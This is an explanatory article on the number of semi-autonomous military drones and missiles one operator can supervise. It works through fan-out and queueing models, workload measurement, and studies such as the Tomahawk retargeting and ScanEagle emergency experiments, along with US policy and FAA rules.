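# How Many Semi-Autonomous Military Systems Can One Person Supervise?

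## What supervising many machines asks of one person

A semi-autonomous military system is a vehicle or weapon that does some tasks alone, such as navigating, and needs a person for others, such as choosing or approving a target. Examples include reconnaissance drones, robot ground vehicles and some air-defence launchers. The person in charge usually exercises supervisory control, which means setting goals and intervening occasionally instead of steering continuously. Because a supervised vehicle can run on its own for periods of time, armed forces hope operators can use those periods to supervise more vehicles. One operator with four drones works at a control ratio of one to four, and military planners hope to go well beyond that.

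### Why armed forces want it

Older military drones can need up to 150 to 200 people per aircraft, counting maintenance, piloting and targeting crews, according to Richard Drake's *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a guest commentary published by the London defence institute RUSI in March 2026. Cheap attack drones need far fewer, but most still take at least one operator each, and training an operator for a traditional remotely piloted weapon takes three to four weeks. A force that wants thousands of drones may run out of people before it runs out of machines, so Drake treats human attention as the limiting factor.

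Drake proposes having software fly the drones instead of people. The operator gives orders such as "investigate this track", and the software handles the routes, keeps the vehicles apart and ranks the alerts. The operator still authorises attacks and redirects the group when the situation changes. Drake expects this to save manpower and to keep more people away from the front, where their radio emissions reveal their position. It should also let drones with different jobs work as a team, so that one finds a target, another confirms it and another strikes. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* makes a similar case for Britain, but acknowledges that swarms have appeared in live-fire trials and not on any meaningful scale in Ukraine.

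This is plausible, but Drake cites no test of how many platforms a supervisor can handle. Some of an older drone's large crew repair it and prepare it for flight, and a better control station does not reduce that work.

### The work, step by step

Suppose one operator has four drones and orders to find a mobile missile launcher in a valley. The operator first plans where to search, which routes to avoid, when a drone must turn back, and where nobody may fire. The operator then assigns each drone an area, perhaps a quarter of the valley, and puts the one with the best camera over the road. Most of this can happen before take-off, when there is time to think, but it rarely stays finished because every surprise in the air makes the operator revisit the plan.

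Once the drones are up, the operator's job is mostly monitoring. This depends on situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. For example, the operator sees that drone 3 has slowed down, realises that it is flying into a headwind, and works out that it will no longer have the battery to get home. The operator has to do this for all four drones and also keep track of how they affect one another (if drone 3 leaves, the bridge is left unwatched).

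A supervisor has to notice when a machine has a problem, but people are bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Reliable automation can make it worse, because a drone that seldom fails leaves its supervisor with little to do except wait. Alarms help, but operators stop reacting to them when too many are false.

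The operator must then diagnose the problem. A frozen picture could mean a broken camera, a jammed radio link or a destroyed drone, and each calls for a different response. Intervening may take a few seconds if a new waypoint is enough, or several minutes if the operator has to fly the drone by hand. During that time, the other drones go largely unwatched.

Approving the use of force is fundamentally different from other supervisory tasks because a mistake can kill the wrong people. Under management by consent, the machine proposes an attack and waits for approval. Under management by exception, it attacks unless the operator intervenes. The difference matters most when the operator is busy elsewhere. Waiting for consent may then mean losing a target, while management by exception may let a weapon fire at something no person has looked at.

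Neither arrangement guarantees a real check, because operators may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. An operator may approve a target because the software labelled it a launcher, or miss a launcher because the software raised no alert. An operator with little time has more reason to rely on the label.

Finally, the operator hands the four drones over to the next shift or to another unit. The new operator starts without the previous operator's situation awareness and has to learn quickly where each drone is, what is wrong with it and what it has permission to do.

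### When two problems collide

An example with made-up timings shows why the number of vehicles matters even when the operator is idle for most of the mission. Drone 2 spots a possible launcher, which will drive under trees in 120 seconds. The operator needs 90 seconds to judge whether it is a launcher and whether civilians are nearby. Thirty seconds into that check, drone 4 reports a failing battery, and the operator has 60 seconds to find it a safe place to land, which takes 40. The two tasks now need another 100 seconds of the operator's time, but the possible launcher will be under the trees in 90.

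Either problem alone is manageable. Together they are not:

- If the operator finishes with the launcher first, work on drone 4 starts at 90 seconds, which is the moment its time runs out. The drone crashes.
- If the operator switches to drone 4 at once, it is safe at 70 seconds. The launcher still needs another 60 seconds of study, plus perhaps 15 to pick up the thread, so the judgment comes at 145 seconds. The launcher has gone.

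Researchers use "wait time" to mean the time a vehicle needs attention but does not get it. Here drone 4 waits 60 seconds in one case, and drone 2 waits 40 seconds in the other. Yet if nothing else happens in a ten-minute mission, the operator who switches is busy for 145 of the 600 seconds. Utilization, the share of time spent on tasks, is then about 24%, so on average the operator has plenty of spare time.

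The operator can also cut the 90-second judgment to 50 seconds, save the drone and approve the strike in time. This third option is the worrying one, because the judgment is rushed but nothing would look wrong on paper.

The more vehicles one person supervises, the more likely it is that two will need attention at once. Four drones make six pairs that can have trouble at the same moment, and eight drones make 28. Counting pairs this way assumes that faults are independent, but in war they often share a cause. One jammer, for example, can cut the links to all eight drones. Software can prevent some of these overlaps, for instance by landing a drone without asking the operator. The standard estimate of how many vehicles one operator can serve, called fan-out, starts from how long each vehicle can go without attention and how much of the operator's time it then needs.

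### Measuring workload

Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person relative to that person's capacity. Overload is demand beyond the level at which performance is expected to fall. Researchers measure workload separately from performance because an operator can compensate for a while by trying harder, so performance may look fine until shortly before it drops sharply.

The most familiar instrument is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed in the 1980s. After a task, participants rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own performance, effort and frustration, each on a scale from 0 to 100. In the original version they also see the six scales in all 15 possible pairs and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The number of times a participant picks a scale becomes its weight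 $w_i$, and with the ratings $r_i$ the score is

$$\text{TLX} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i r_i$$

Many researchers skip the weights and average the six ratings.

The index is easy to administer and works for almost any task. But it relies on memory and usually reduces a whole mission to one number. The operator in the valley would have to give a single rating for eight dull minutes and two desperate ones. People also use the scales differently, and there is no agreed score at which overload begins, so a score of 60 means little without a comparison condition.

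Another method is to add a secondary task. While supervising the drones, the operator also answers a radio call or presses a button when a light comes on, if they can. Slower or missed responses suggest that the drones are using up the operator's spare capacity. Unlike the questionnaire, this method captures changes during the mission. However, the secondary task adds work of its own. Some participants drop it early, while others neglect the drones to keep up with it, and a listening task may barely interfere with a visual one. Researchers can make the task less artificial by choosing one that operators already do, such as replying to text messages from headquarters.

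Physiological sensors record signals such as heart rate, pupil size or the brain's electrical activity second by second without interrupting the operator, and could in principle warn of overload before it happens. The signals are hard to interpret, however, because pupils respond to light as well as to mental effort, and the heart responds to heat, movement and fear. Sensors also need calibration for each person, and a signal that is clean in a laboratory may be useless in a moving armoured vehicle. Even a clear rise in strain would not show which drone or decision caused it.

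### Three sources of strain

A workload score also combines burdens that have different remedies. One is the volume of information. Four drones can send four video streams along with maps, status reports and messages, and data overload occurs when a person can't sort and interpret everything in the time available. Better displays and software that filters or merges the streams can reduce the overload, but they also keep some information from the operator, who has no way of knowing if the filter drops the only frame showing a child.

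Making decisions is a separate burden, which depends on how many there are, how hard each one is and how soon it is due. An operator with a single uncluttered screen could still face three requests to fire in the same minute. Fewer requests, more time for each or a second person to share them would help more than a tidier screen.

Operators also have self-protection duties while supervising, such as watching their surroundings, moving, hiding and defending their own vehicle. If the operator in the valley mission hears an enemy drone overhead and runs for cover, all four drones wait, however good the software is. Drake expects one-to-many control to ease this burden, since small teams could work from protected positions and move often. But in the same RUSI commentary, he wants aircraft, ships and ground units to act as command nodes for uncrewed platforms, and operators there would still have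 to protect themselves. A laboratory test leaves this burden out because the participant is seated and safe, so its result is probably closer to an upper limit than to what the same person could manage in combat.

### What the rules require

The number of systems per operator matters legally because human control over force takes time. An operator who needs 90 seconds to judge a target can judge six in ten minutes if they do nothing else. If software proposes twenty targets in that time, the operator must either let most of them go or approve them without fully judging them.

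The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and requires operators to take appropriate care and follow the law of war. Its policy section does not set a maximum number of weapons per operator or define "appropriate levels" in a way that would imply one. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, noted in March 2023 that the department had again left the phrase unexplained.

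Some of the directive's more concrete requirements affect how many systems one person can supervise. Interfaces must show the system's status and make clear which actions are the operator's and which are the machine's. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the intended time and area must end the attack or get further input from the operator. This is a sensible safeguard for one weapon, but a person supervising twenty may receive all of their requests for input. The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles, so it does not affect how many scout drones one soldier supervises.

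The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update to the text, but it is unconfirmed whether the update has appeared. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon, worried that a hasty revision could limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

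NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report of June 2026, covers an April revision to targeting doctrine. The revision describes future systems in which AI starts actions while humans monitor, whereas at present a human starts them. That seems like a step towards management by exception, though a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

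US civil aviation rules, by contrast, do set a numerical limit. Nobody may fly, command or act as visual observer for more than one unmanned aircraft at the same time, according to Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.35 Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive the limit, and its *ASHub Waiver Instructions* mention light shows, farm surveys and large-scale mapping as candidates, provided that automation and monitoring keep the risk down. The limit was still in force in mid-2026, when the FAA's *Part 107 Waivers* listed flying several small drones with one pilot among the operations that need a waiver. A separate rule for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight, Part 108, had been under federal review since 10 July 2026, and the FAA had until 7 December to issue it, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

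Waivers are becoming easier to get. Skydio's *The BVLOS revolution continues*, sponsored content from a drone manufacturer, reports that the FAA let a single Las Vegas police pilot oversee up to four drones in September 2025. It also reports that twelve more public safety agencies received approval in 2026 through a streamlined process. Four is the same number as in the valley, but the work is much lighter. Skydio's examples include pre-programmed patrols and sending a fresh drone to relieve one with a low battery. The pilots can work from a command centre, and none of the examples involves a decision to fire.

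## Missiles redirected in flight and the formula for operator capacity

The FAA considered only one kind of flying when it let a Las Vegas police pilot oversee four drones. An armed force with missiles, scout drones and ground robots would rather calculate how many systems one person can supervise from the job they are doing. The usual starting point is fan-out, a formula that robotics researchers Michael Goodrich, Dan Olsen and Stephen Wood developed in the early 2000s for people controlling ground robots.

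### Deriving fan-out

The formula needs two measurements. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle performs acceptably without attention. It can end suddenly, when an engine fails, or gradually, as a navigation system drifts until the vehicle is too far off course. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator must then attend to the vehicle before leaving it alone again.

Each vehicle therefore repeats a cycle that lasts NT + IT, and it occupies the operator for IT of that cycle. The number of vehicles that fit into one cycle is

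$$FO = \frac{NT + IT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

Suppose each drone can fly alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of help. Fan-out is 10/2 + 1 = 6. The operator helps drone 1 for two minutes, helps drones 2 to 6 over the next ten, and gets back to drone 1 just as it needs help again. The "plus one" is the drone the operator is helping while the other five fly alone.

This only works if every drone needs help exactly on schedule, and it keeps the operator busy for the whole of every twelve-minute cycle. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore treat the result as an ideal upper bound. A realistic estimate has to allow for how busy a person can be before performance drops, and a US Navy missile project produced some of the evidence on that.

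### The Tomahawk experiment

Early Tomahawk cruise missiles were fire-and-forget, so nobody could change a missile's target after launch. The Tactical Tomahawk can switch to a new target in flight, and somebody has to choose it. *The tactical Tomahawk conundrum*, a paper on designing software for that person, noted that the Navy would need an entire system of human control where none had existed.

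*The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) describes a simulator for redirecting missiles in flight. One screen showed the missiles and targets on a map, with a time bar for each missile's launch, impact and remaining fuel. The other had a table to help the operator choose a missile for a new target, and a chat box. The missiles flew and navigated by themselves. The operator monitored them and, when a new target appeared, redirected one according to the rules of engagement and orders from superiors.

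*Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007) compared loads of 8, 12 and 16 missiles in a study of 42 Navy personnel.

As a secondary task, operators answered questions in a chat box, such as how many missiles would have hit their targets by a certain time, or which missile could reach a given target soonest. Cummings measured workload by how long they took to answer. By that measure, workload was higher during retargeting than during monitoring, and it rose with the complexity of the scenarios and the number of missiles. She measured situation awareness by whether the answers were correct, but found no significant difference between workload levels. She thought the questions may have been too insensitive, or the chat may have disturbed the awareness she was trying to measure.

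Chat distracted many operators, who answered every question before turning to an urgent retargeting problem, even though the experimenters had told everyone repeatedly that retargeting came first and chat last. Cummings classed people as "chatty" if they were still answering a message ten seconds after a retargeting alert. Chatty operators had lower overall performance scores (a correlation of about −0.29). She called this analysis exploratory, and the cause may run the other way, since operators struggling with the missiles may turn to questions they can answer. But Navy crews were already using chat in operations, so a real missile controller would probably face the same distraction, which a count of missiles would not include.

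In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues (2007) say operators in the missile experiment could handle up to twelve missiles, which places the drop in performance between the 12-missile and 16-missile conditions. Cummings and Mitchell cite the experiment and two other works for the more general claim that performance gets significantly worse once an operator's utilization passes 70%.

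In the earlier example, the 70% threshold lowers the number of drones from six to four. Four drones keep the operator busy for eight minutes in every twelve, or 67% of the time, and a fifth would raise that to 83%. But staying below 70% doesn't guarantee good performance, since the operator in the valley mission lost the launcher while busy about 24% of the time.

An operator who can supervise twelve missiles also can't necessarily supervise twelve drones. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues point out that a Tomahawk flies fast and doesn't come back, which leaves little time or fuel for anything beyond choosing its goal. The operator doesn't have to find it a place to land or spend an hour searching its video. In October 2015 the missile's maker, Raytheon, announced that it and the Navy had run tests to show that controllers could redirect several missiles at once. Shephard Media's *Raytheon demonstrates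 Tomahawk re-targeting* describes a missile that photographed battle damage, sent the image to a fleet headquarters and circled to await instructions. That shows the satellite link working, but not how many missiles one controller can manage well.

### Adding the time vehicles wait

Simple fan-out doesn't account for how long vehicles wait for their operator. Cummings and Mitchell distinguish three kinds of wait. A vehicle waits during the interaction (WTI), while the operator remembers what it was doing, works out what is wrong, decides what to do and sends the command. It waits in a queue (WTQ) when the operator is busy with another vehicle. It waits because of lost situation awareness (WTSA) when the operator hasn't noticed that it needs attention.

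Their revised formula is

$$WT = \sum_{i=1}^{X} WTQ_i + \sum_{j=1}^{Y} WTSA_j$$

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT(WTI) + WT} + 1$$

where X is the number of queues that build up and Y the number of periods of lost awareness. The brackets in IT(WTI) don't mean multiplication. They show that interaction time already includes WTI, so WT covers only the other two kinds of wait.

If each drone in the earlier example waits three minutes for attention, the denominator grows from two minutes to five and fan-out falls to 10/5 + 1 = 3. The operator can now supervise half as many drones, although the drones are just as capable and each still needs only two minutes of work.

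Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits in a simulated attack on enemy air defences. Each participant supervised four identical drones that flew themselves, with targets and routes planned before takeoff. The participant watched their progress, rerouted them around moving or new threats, and could ask for a later strike time when a drone was running late. In most conditions the participant also gave the commands to arm and fire. A simulated superior officer asked questions throughout.

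The twelve participants were students, officer cadets and serving military personnel. Nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated drones in service. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, they had to complete a practice mission with no more than two replanning or targeting mistakes. They then did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and the other with thirteen.

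The software came in four versions, with three participants assigned to each:

- a table of times and targets
- a coloured timeline with the same information
- a timeline that also highlighted coming bottlenecks and suggested how to avoid them
- a timeline with management by exception, where the software armed and fired by itself if the rules of engagement allowed it, unless the participant used a 30-second window to veto the action

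The average interaction wait was 82 seconds, and the average queue wait was 35 seconds. Waits from lost situation awareness averaged 264 seconds, more than the other two combined, though all three varied widely. These waits occurred when, for example, participants forgot to fire and left a drone circling, or let one fly into a threat area without trying to turn it away. Lost awareness accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

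Adding these waits to the formula lowered predicted capacity in the harder session by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The drop was smallest, at 36%, under management by exception. Participants using that software did not have to handle arming and firing, but they still had to notice when a drone needed a new route.

The bottleneck warnings backfired. Participants who had them kept adjusting the schedule to remove every predicted problem, and a suggested fix sometimes created a new conflict elsewhere. Meanwhile, they lost track of the drones, and Cummings and Mitchell concluded that these participants were not effectively controlling even four drones. Advice also takes attention, and this group received more advice than participants who had only the plain timeline.

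These percentages should be read with caution. Cummings and Mitchell say that the small number of participants limits how far the results generalise, and the 36% figure rests on three people, each in a single half-hour session. The simulator also ran several times faster than real time, which shortened the drones' flights but not the time participants needed to think, so the drones probably needed attention more often than they would in a real mission of several hours. However, the short sessions may have made the task easier in another way, because participants did not have to stay alert for several hours.

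The experimenters counted a wait as lost awareness when a drone had a problem and the participant was doing nothing. Some of those participants may have been silently thinking about the problem. But if most of the waiting did happen while people were inactive, utilization is a poor way to detect it, because operators can be well under the 70% threshold when they haven't noticed that a drone needs help.

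Using time to judge management by exception has a more serious problem. The formula counts only delay, and no drone has to wait when the software is about to fire at the wrong target and nobody vetoes it. The formula can therefore give a high capacity to an operator who lets every attack go ahead.

### Why the published numbers range from 1 to 12

In simulations published by 2008, one operator controlled from one to twelve aircraft. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues gathered several of these simulations and a study of air traffic controllers, and took from each the largest number of aircraft that an operator had handled effectively.

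| Work left to the operator | Vehicles |
|---|---|
| Steering a scout drone and searching for targets | 1 |
| The same work with an autopilot or automatic alerts | 2 |
| Approving plans that software proposes for armed drones | 4 |
| Supervising drones that attack air defences | 5 |
| Setting goals for search munitions that coordinate with one another | 8 |
| Keeping aircraft safely apart as an air traffic controller | 11 |
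| Choosing new targets for Tomahawk missiles | 12 |

Autonomy explains part of the range. In every study, software kept the vehicles in stable flight. Capacity clustered at four or five where software helped with navigation and asked for approval before acting on the mission. It reached eight or more only where software navigated by itself or acted unless someone objected. But the missiles and search munitions at the high end were also one-way weapons that gave operators little to do after choosing a goal. The table therefore can't show how much of the increase came from better software. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues also had to assign the autonomy levels themselves, to studies designed to answer other questions.

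More autonomy doesn't always help. In experiments by Heath Ruff and colleagues with up to four drones, people performed better and had better situation awareness when the automation needed their approval for each action (management by consent) than when it acted unless they objected (management by exception). The automation made mistakes, and approving each action gave people more chance to catch them.

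Estimates of operator capacity also depend on what performance researchers accept as good enough. In most of these studies, an expert observer made that judgment. In an experiment by Stephen Dixon and colleagues, participants flew one or two scout drones and looked out for unplanned targets along the way. They spotted 92% of these targets with one drone and 79% with two. Whether one person can handle two drones therefore depends on whether a commander can accept missing about a fifth of these targets instead of a twelfth. That might be acceptable for mapping farmland, but probably not for finding missile launchers.

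Robert Dunlap's team tested four, six and eight armed drones per operator but limited the final design to four. In one experiment, operators became so used to correct proposals that they accepted them automatically, and they killed more non-targets when there was more automation. They would have looked efficient if judged only by the number of proposals they handled.

Some published figures are inferred without observing anyone supervise several vehicles. Scholtz (2004), in *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, analysed data on semi-autonomous ground vehicles and concluded that one operator could feasibly control two of them in desert or woodland. The inference is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than observing an operator control two vehicles. Tests on serving drone crews are stronger still, because those participants already know the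 work.

### The estimate of 16, 7 and 4

The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Cognitive Limits on Simultaneous Control of Multiple Unmanned Spacecraft* estimates that one operator can control up to 16 craft when only selecting destinations, 7 when the piloting or missions are moderately complex, and 4 when the craft are complex and of different kinds. It considers an astronaut piloting a fleet of support spacecraft some forty years in the future. There were no experiments on that task to review, so the estimates are judgments based on studies of air traffic control and of drone and missile operators.

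The 16 comes from the Tomahawk work. The agency's report compares the missile operator to a chess grandmaster who walks from board to board, and says the grandmaster can play 16 games before having to analyse each position afresh. It adds that this agrees with earlier research on air traffic control. But 16 was the heaviest load in the missile experiment, and Cummings, Bruni and colleagues put the number that operators could handle at 12. By their account, performance had already dropped at the load the agency gives for the easiest kind of work.

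The figure of 7 comes from adding wait times to the formula, and the report's description matches Cummings and Mitchell's study. Their participants never supervised more than four drones, so 7 can only be an extrapolation. According to the report, this later work also introduced different kinds of aircraft, but Cummings and Mitchell describe theirs as identical.

The figure of 4 rests on Ruff's drone experiments and on the common estimate that working memory holds three to five separate items. The memory estimate adds less support than it seems to, because an operator with a good display doesn't have to keep every drone in memory. The agency's use of the figure for complex craft of different kinds is also doubtful, because Cummings, Bruni and colleagues report that each drone and missile study in their review, including Ruff's, used only one kind of vehicle.

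The scale still correctly shows that capacity falls as the work gets harder, and the air traffic research in the same report supports this. In one simulation, eight Air Force controllers handled 6, 12 and 18 aircraft, and then 12 aircraft at varying levels of difficulty. The experimenters raised the difficulty by mixing different types of aircraft or having more pilots miss their instructions. Performance declined with difficulty but showed no such trend with the number of aircraft. So the descriptions of the work attached to 16, 7 and 4 probably matter more than the numbers, and quoting "seven drones per operator" without saying what the operator has to do omits the more useful information.

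### Mixed fleets, random demand and later models

The fan-out formula assumes that vehicles are identical and independent, that they need help at regular intervals, and that the standard of acceptable performance is already set. Military operations will often violate all of these assumptions, though some violations are easier to correct for than others.

In a mixed fleet, each vehicle takes up a share of the operator's time equal to IT/(NT + IT), and the shares cannot add up to more than one. A drone that flies alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of help takes up a sixth of the operator's time. A ground robot that needs two minutes of help after every two minutes of driving takes up half. One such robot and three such drones would therefore take all of the operator's time, as would six drones.

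Even this leaves out the time an operator needs to reorient when switching from one kind of vehicle to another. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure reorientation separately, because cursor movements showed which drone a participant was working on but not when the participant had understood its situation. *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, 2009) goes beyond a single maximum by modeling the operator and vehicles together to predict how performance changes with the mix of vehicles or the design of the system.

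The formula can overestimate or underestimate how many drones one person can supervise when the drones' needs for attention are not independent. Six separate neglect times would not predict a jammer hitting all six drones at once. Drones that cooperate may need less help than the formula suggests, for instance if one automatically takes over the area of another that has to leave.

Random demand is harder to deal with because it creates queues even when the operator has enough time on average. Suppose the drones still fly alone for ten minutes on average and need two minutes of help on average, but both times vary randomly. Engineers have a standard queueing model for one repairer who looks after several machines, and it fits this case. With N drones and r = IT/NT, the share of time the operator is busy is

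$$U = 1 - \left[\sum_{k=0}^{N} \frac{N!}{(N-k)!}\, r^k\right]^{-1}$$

and a drone that needs help waits on average

$$W = \frac{N \cdot IT}{U} - NT - IT$$

before the operator gets to it. This version assumes that both times follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and long ones rare. The last column below puts each wait into Cummings and Mitchell's formula.

| Drones | Operator busy | Average wait (minutes) | Revised fan-out |
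|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 60% | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 72% | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 81% | 2.8 | 3.1 |

With six drones, the wait is close to the three minutes that cut the estimated capacity to three drones in the earlier example. But three drones would each wait less than three minutes, because the operator would have fewer drones to attend to. The predicted capacity equals the number of drones only when there are four.

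Cummings and Mitchell's own predictions have the same problem, because they used waits measured with four drones to predict capacity for fleets of other sizes. If waits grow with fleet size, predictions below four are too low and predictions above four are too high. The queueing model avoids this by calculating the wait separately for each fleet size, but it assumes that the operator notices every request immediately. In the experiment, most of the waiting came from requests that people had missed. Real waits would therefore be longer than those in the table, and four drones could be too many.

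Other researchers have built on the same idea. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* models the tasks moving through a team instead of counting vehicles, which makes sense when two drones can generate more work than ten missiles. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (2014) adapts fan-out to demand that changes during a mission. Its model uses eye movements to estimate which vehicles the operator is attending to and predicts failures in real time. The study measured overload by the damage that simulated drones suffered while crossing hazardous areas. The model also worked on variations of the original task, but this does not show that it would work for a different job or in combat.

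Someone must choose the standard of acceptable performance, because no formula can determine it. If a commander will let a drone drift for sixteen minutes instead of ten, fan-out rises from six to nine with the same drone and operator. Cummings, Nehme and Crandall (2007), in *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs*, noted that many experiments had studied particular tasks, but few models could predict capacity. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe combining experimental data with a computer search and judging each fleet by its total cost, including fuel, missed targets and delays caused by the operator. The best number was between two and four armed drones, and performance became significantly worse beyond about five. This method at least makes the standard explicit, so anyone who thinks a missed target should count for more can change its weight and run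 the model again.

In nearly all of these calculations, each extra vehicle adds to the operator's work. With group command, the operator gives one order to many vehicles and software divides the work among them, so each extra vehicle adds less. This is how a trial by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could put one commander in charge of about a hundred robots.

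## Trained drone crews given more than one aircraft

In the 2000s, a pilot flew each of the US Air Force's armed Predator drones from a ground station while a sensor operator worked its cameras. The Air Force tried giving one pilot four Predators, although they had no software for commanding them as a group.

### One pilot for four Predators

The Air Force was short of drone pilots, partly because it limited who could do the job. StrategyPage (2005), a military news site, reported that the Air Force insisted on officers who were already pilots of crewed aircraft, while the other services let sergeants who were not pilots fly their drones. If each pilot could handle several Predators, the Air Force could ease the shortage without changing its rule.

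Its solution was multi-aircraft control, a ground station from which one pilot could fly up to four Predators. Over southern Nevada, testers flew two at once on 12 and 13 September 2005 and four at once on the next two days, according to DefenceTalk's *Predators fly first four ship sorties*.

The ratio of one to four counts only the pilot. Every Predator kept its own sensor operator, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now, the Predator Four-Ship*. The new station therefore needed five people instead of the eight in four ordinary crews, and four of the five were still watching one video stream each. The pilot could attack a target with one aircraft and cope with the other three because they were only circling. Two days of flights over Nevada could not show what a pilot would do if two aircraft found targets at the same time.

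Lieutenant General Donald Hoffman, the Air Force's military deputy for acquisition, wanted to use pilots even more sparingly. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he thought a sensor operator could watch a site without a pilot on many missions, and a pilot would take over for an airstrike. The Air Force had one four-aircraft console at the time, at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada.

In its *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009), the Air Force expected multi-aircraft control and greater autonomy to overcome many of its manpower problems. General Norton Schwartz, the chief of staff, said the unmanned aircraft program should move toward multi-aircraft control, according to the Air Force's *Air Force leaders roll out UAS flight plan*.

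Mathewson (2009), an Air Force briefing from that July, describes a plan for each station to run two patrols, with a separate station for aircraft in transit. A patrol meant keeping one aircraft over an area around the clock, which took ten pilots working in shifts. Fifty patrols therefore needed 500 pilots, and another 70 flew the seven aircraft in transit at any given time. With multi-aircraft control and more automation, the Air Force hoped to reduce the total from 570 pilots to 150.

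Giving each pilot more aircraft accounts for less than a third of that saving. In Mathewson's figures, 25 of the patrols become automated and need 25 pilots to monitor them, instead of 250 to fly them. The other 25 patrols use multi-aircraft control, which halves their pilots from 250 to 125. The remaining 70 pilots saved are those no longer needed for transit. The briefing illustrated the idea with a container port where one operator runs six automated cranes, but an aircraft that breaks down can't stay where it is, as a crane can.

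Multi-aircraft control was still being tested at Creech that summer, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Persistence-Plus Cockpit*. Five years later, the Air Force still treated it as something to develop. *RPA Vector* (2014), the U.S. Air Force's long-term plan for its larger drones, called the method "mission and environment dependent". Crews could still spend several hours flying each aircraft to or from its patrol area, and the Air Force wanted a new workstation to let one crew manage several aircraft in transit. Mathewson's briefing had scheduled such a workstation for 2012.

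One pilot per aircraft remained the normal arrangement. When the Air Force published a later plan for small drones, Colonel Brandon Baker, its director of remotely piloted aircraft capabilities, was still calling for pilots to move from controlling one aircraft to being in charge of a fleet, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved*.

The Air Force did not explain in the *RPA Vector* why four-aircraft flying never became routine. A lack of need is an unlikely reason, because GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found in 2020 that the service was still short of drone pilots and sensor operators. The plan's emphasis on transit suggests that the workload over a target was a likelier obstacle. Little happens on the way to a patrol area, so one pilot can watch several aircraft. Over a target, a pilot may have to follow a car, stay clear of other aircraft and prepare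 a strike, and nobody knows in advance which aircraft will need this next. Keeping spare pilots ready would use up much of the saving in pilots. This is an inference, and unsuitable equipment may have mattered just as much, since the Air Force thought that even transit required a new workstation.

### Six ScanEagle operators and their emergencies

The US Navy has tested what happens when several aircraft do need their operator at once. For the Naval Special Warfare Command, McGuire and Monarrez (2021), in *Effectiveness of Human-Autonomy Teams in UAV Operations*, observed six operators of the ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone that crews launch from a catapult. The operators sat at a ScanEagle control station set up for four simulated aircraft and worked through four scenarios:

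- They checked and launched four aircraft one after another, and each aircraft had an emergency at a different time.
- They managed four aircraft with engine failures, and had to keep them apart while deciding which to recover first.
- They managed two aircraft with engine failures and two in uncontrolled climbs.
- They managed four aircraft that each had a critical or catastrophic emergency.

Five of the six operators violated airspace while managing more than one aircraft. There was also a collision, and operators left aircraft in airspace they had not been cleared to use. They missed some faults and misdiagnosed others.

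The operators said they struggled when two or more faults coincided, and found it hard to avoid tunnel vision, where they concentrated on one emergency and stopped noticing the rest. Their mistakes were consistent with this. An operator working through the engine-failure procedure for one drone may be too busy to see that another is climbing out of its permitted airspace. The time the second drone spends waiting for attention counts as wait time caused by lost situation awareness.

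The operators' pupils were also larger when they had one or more additional aircraft, which McGuire and Monarrez interpreted as a higher cognitive load than managing one. This shows that extra aircraft took more effort, but not at what point the operators became overloaded. The errors are better evidence of that. McGuire and Monarrez concluded from the errors, the pupil measurements and the operators' comments that ScanEagle crews were not ready to control several aircraft each.

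That conclusion is fair for the emergencies they tested, but six people are a small sample, and the scenarios were extreme. Four aircraft rarely fail together unless the failures share a cause, such as ice or jamming. In the scenario with two engine failures and two uncontrolled climbs, operators had to choose between preventing an airspace violation and recovering a failing aircraft, so allowing some violations may have been the less harmful choice. McGuire and Monarrez also don't report how many collisions or missed faults occurred, or whether two aircraft caused as much trouble as four.

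Experience could matter too. McGuire and Monarrez planned to observe novices who had just finished training and experts with at least five years' experience, with and without a software agent to help them supervise. Their published results don't separate these groups, so it is unclear whether the experts coped better or whether the software helped.

### How fifteen drones became three

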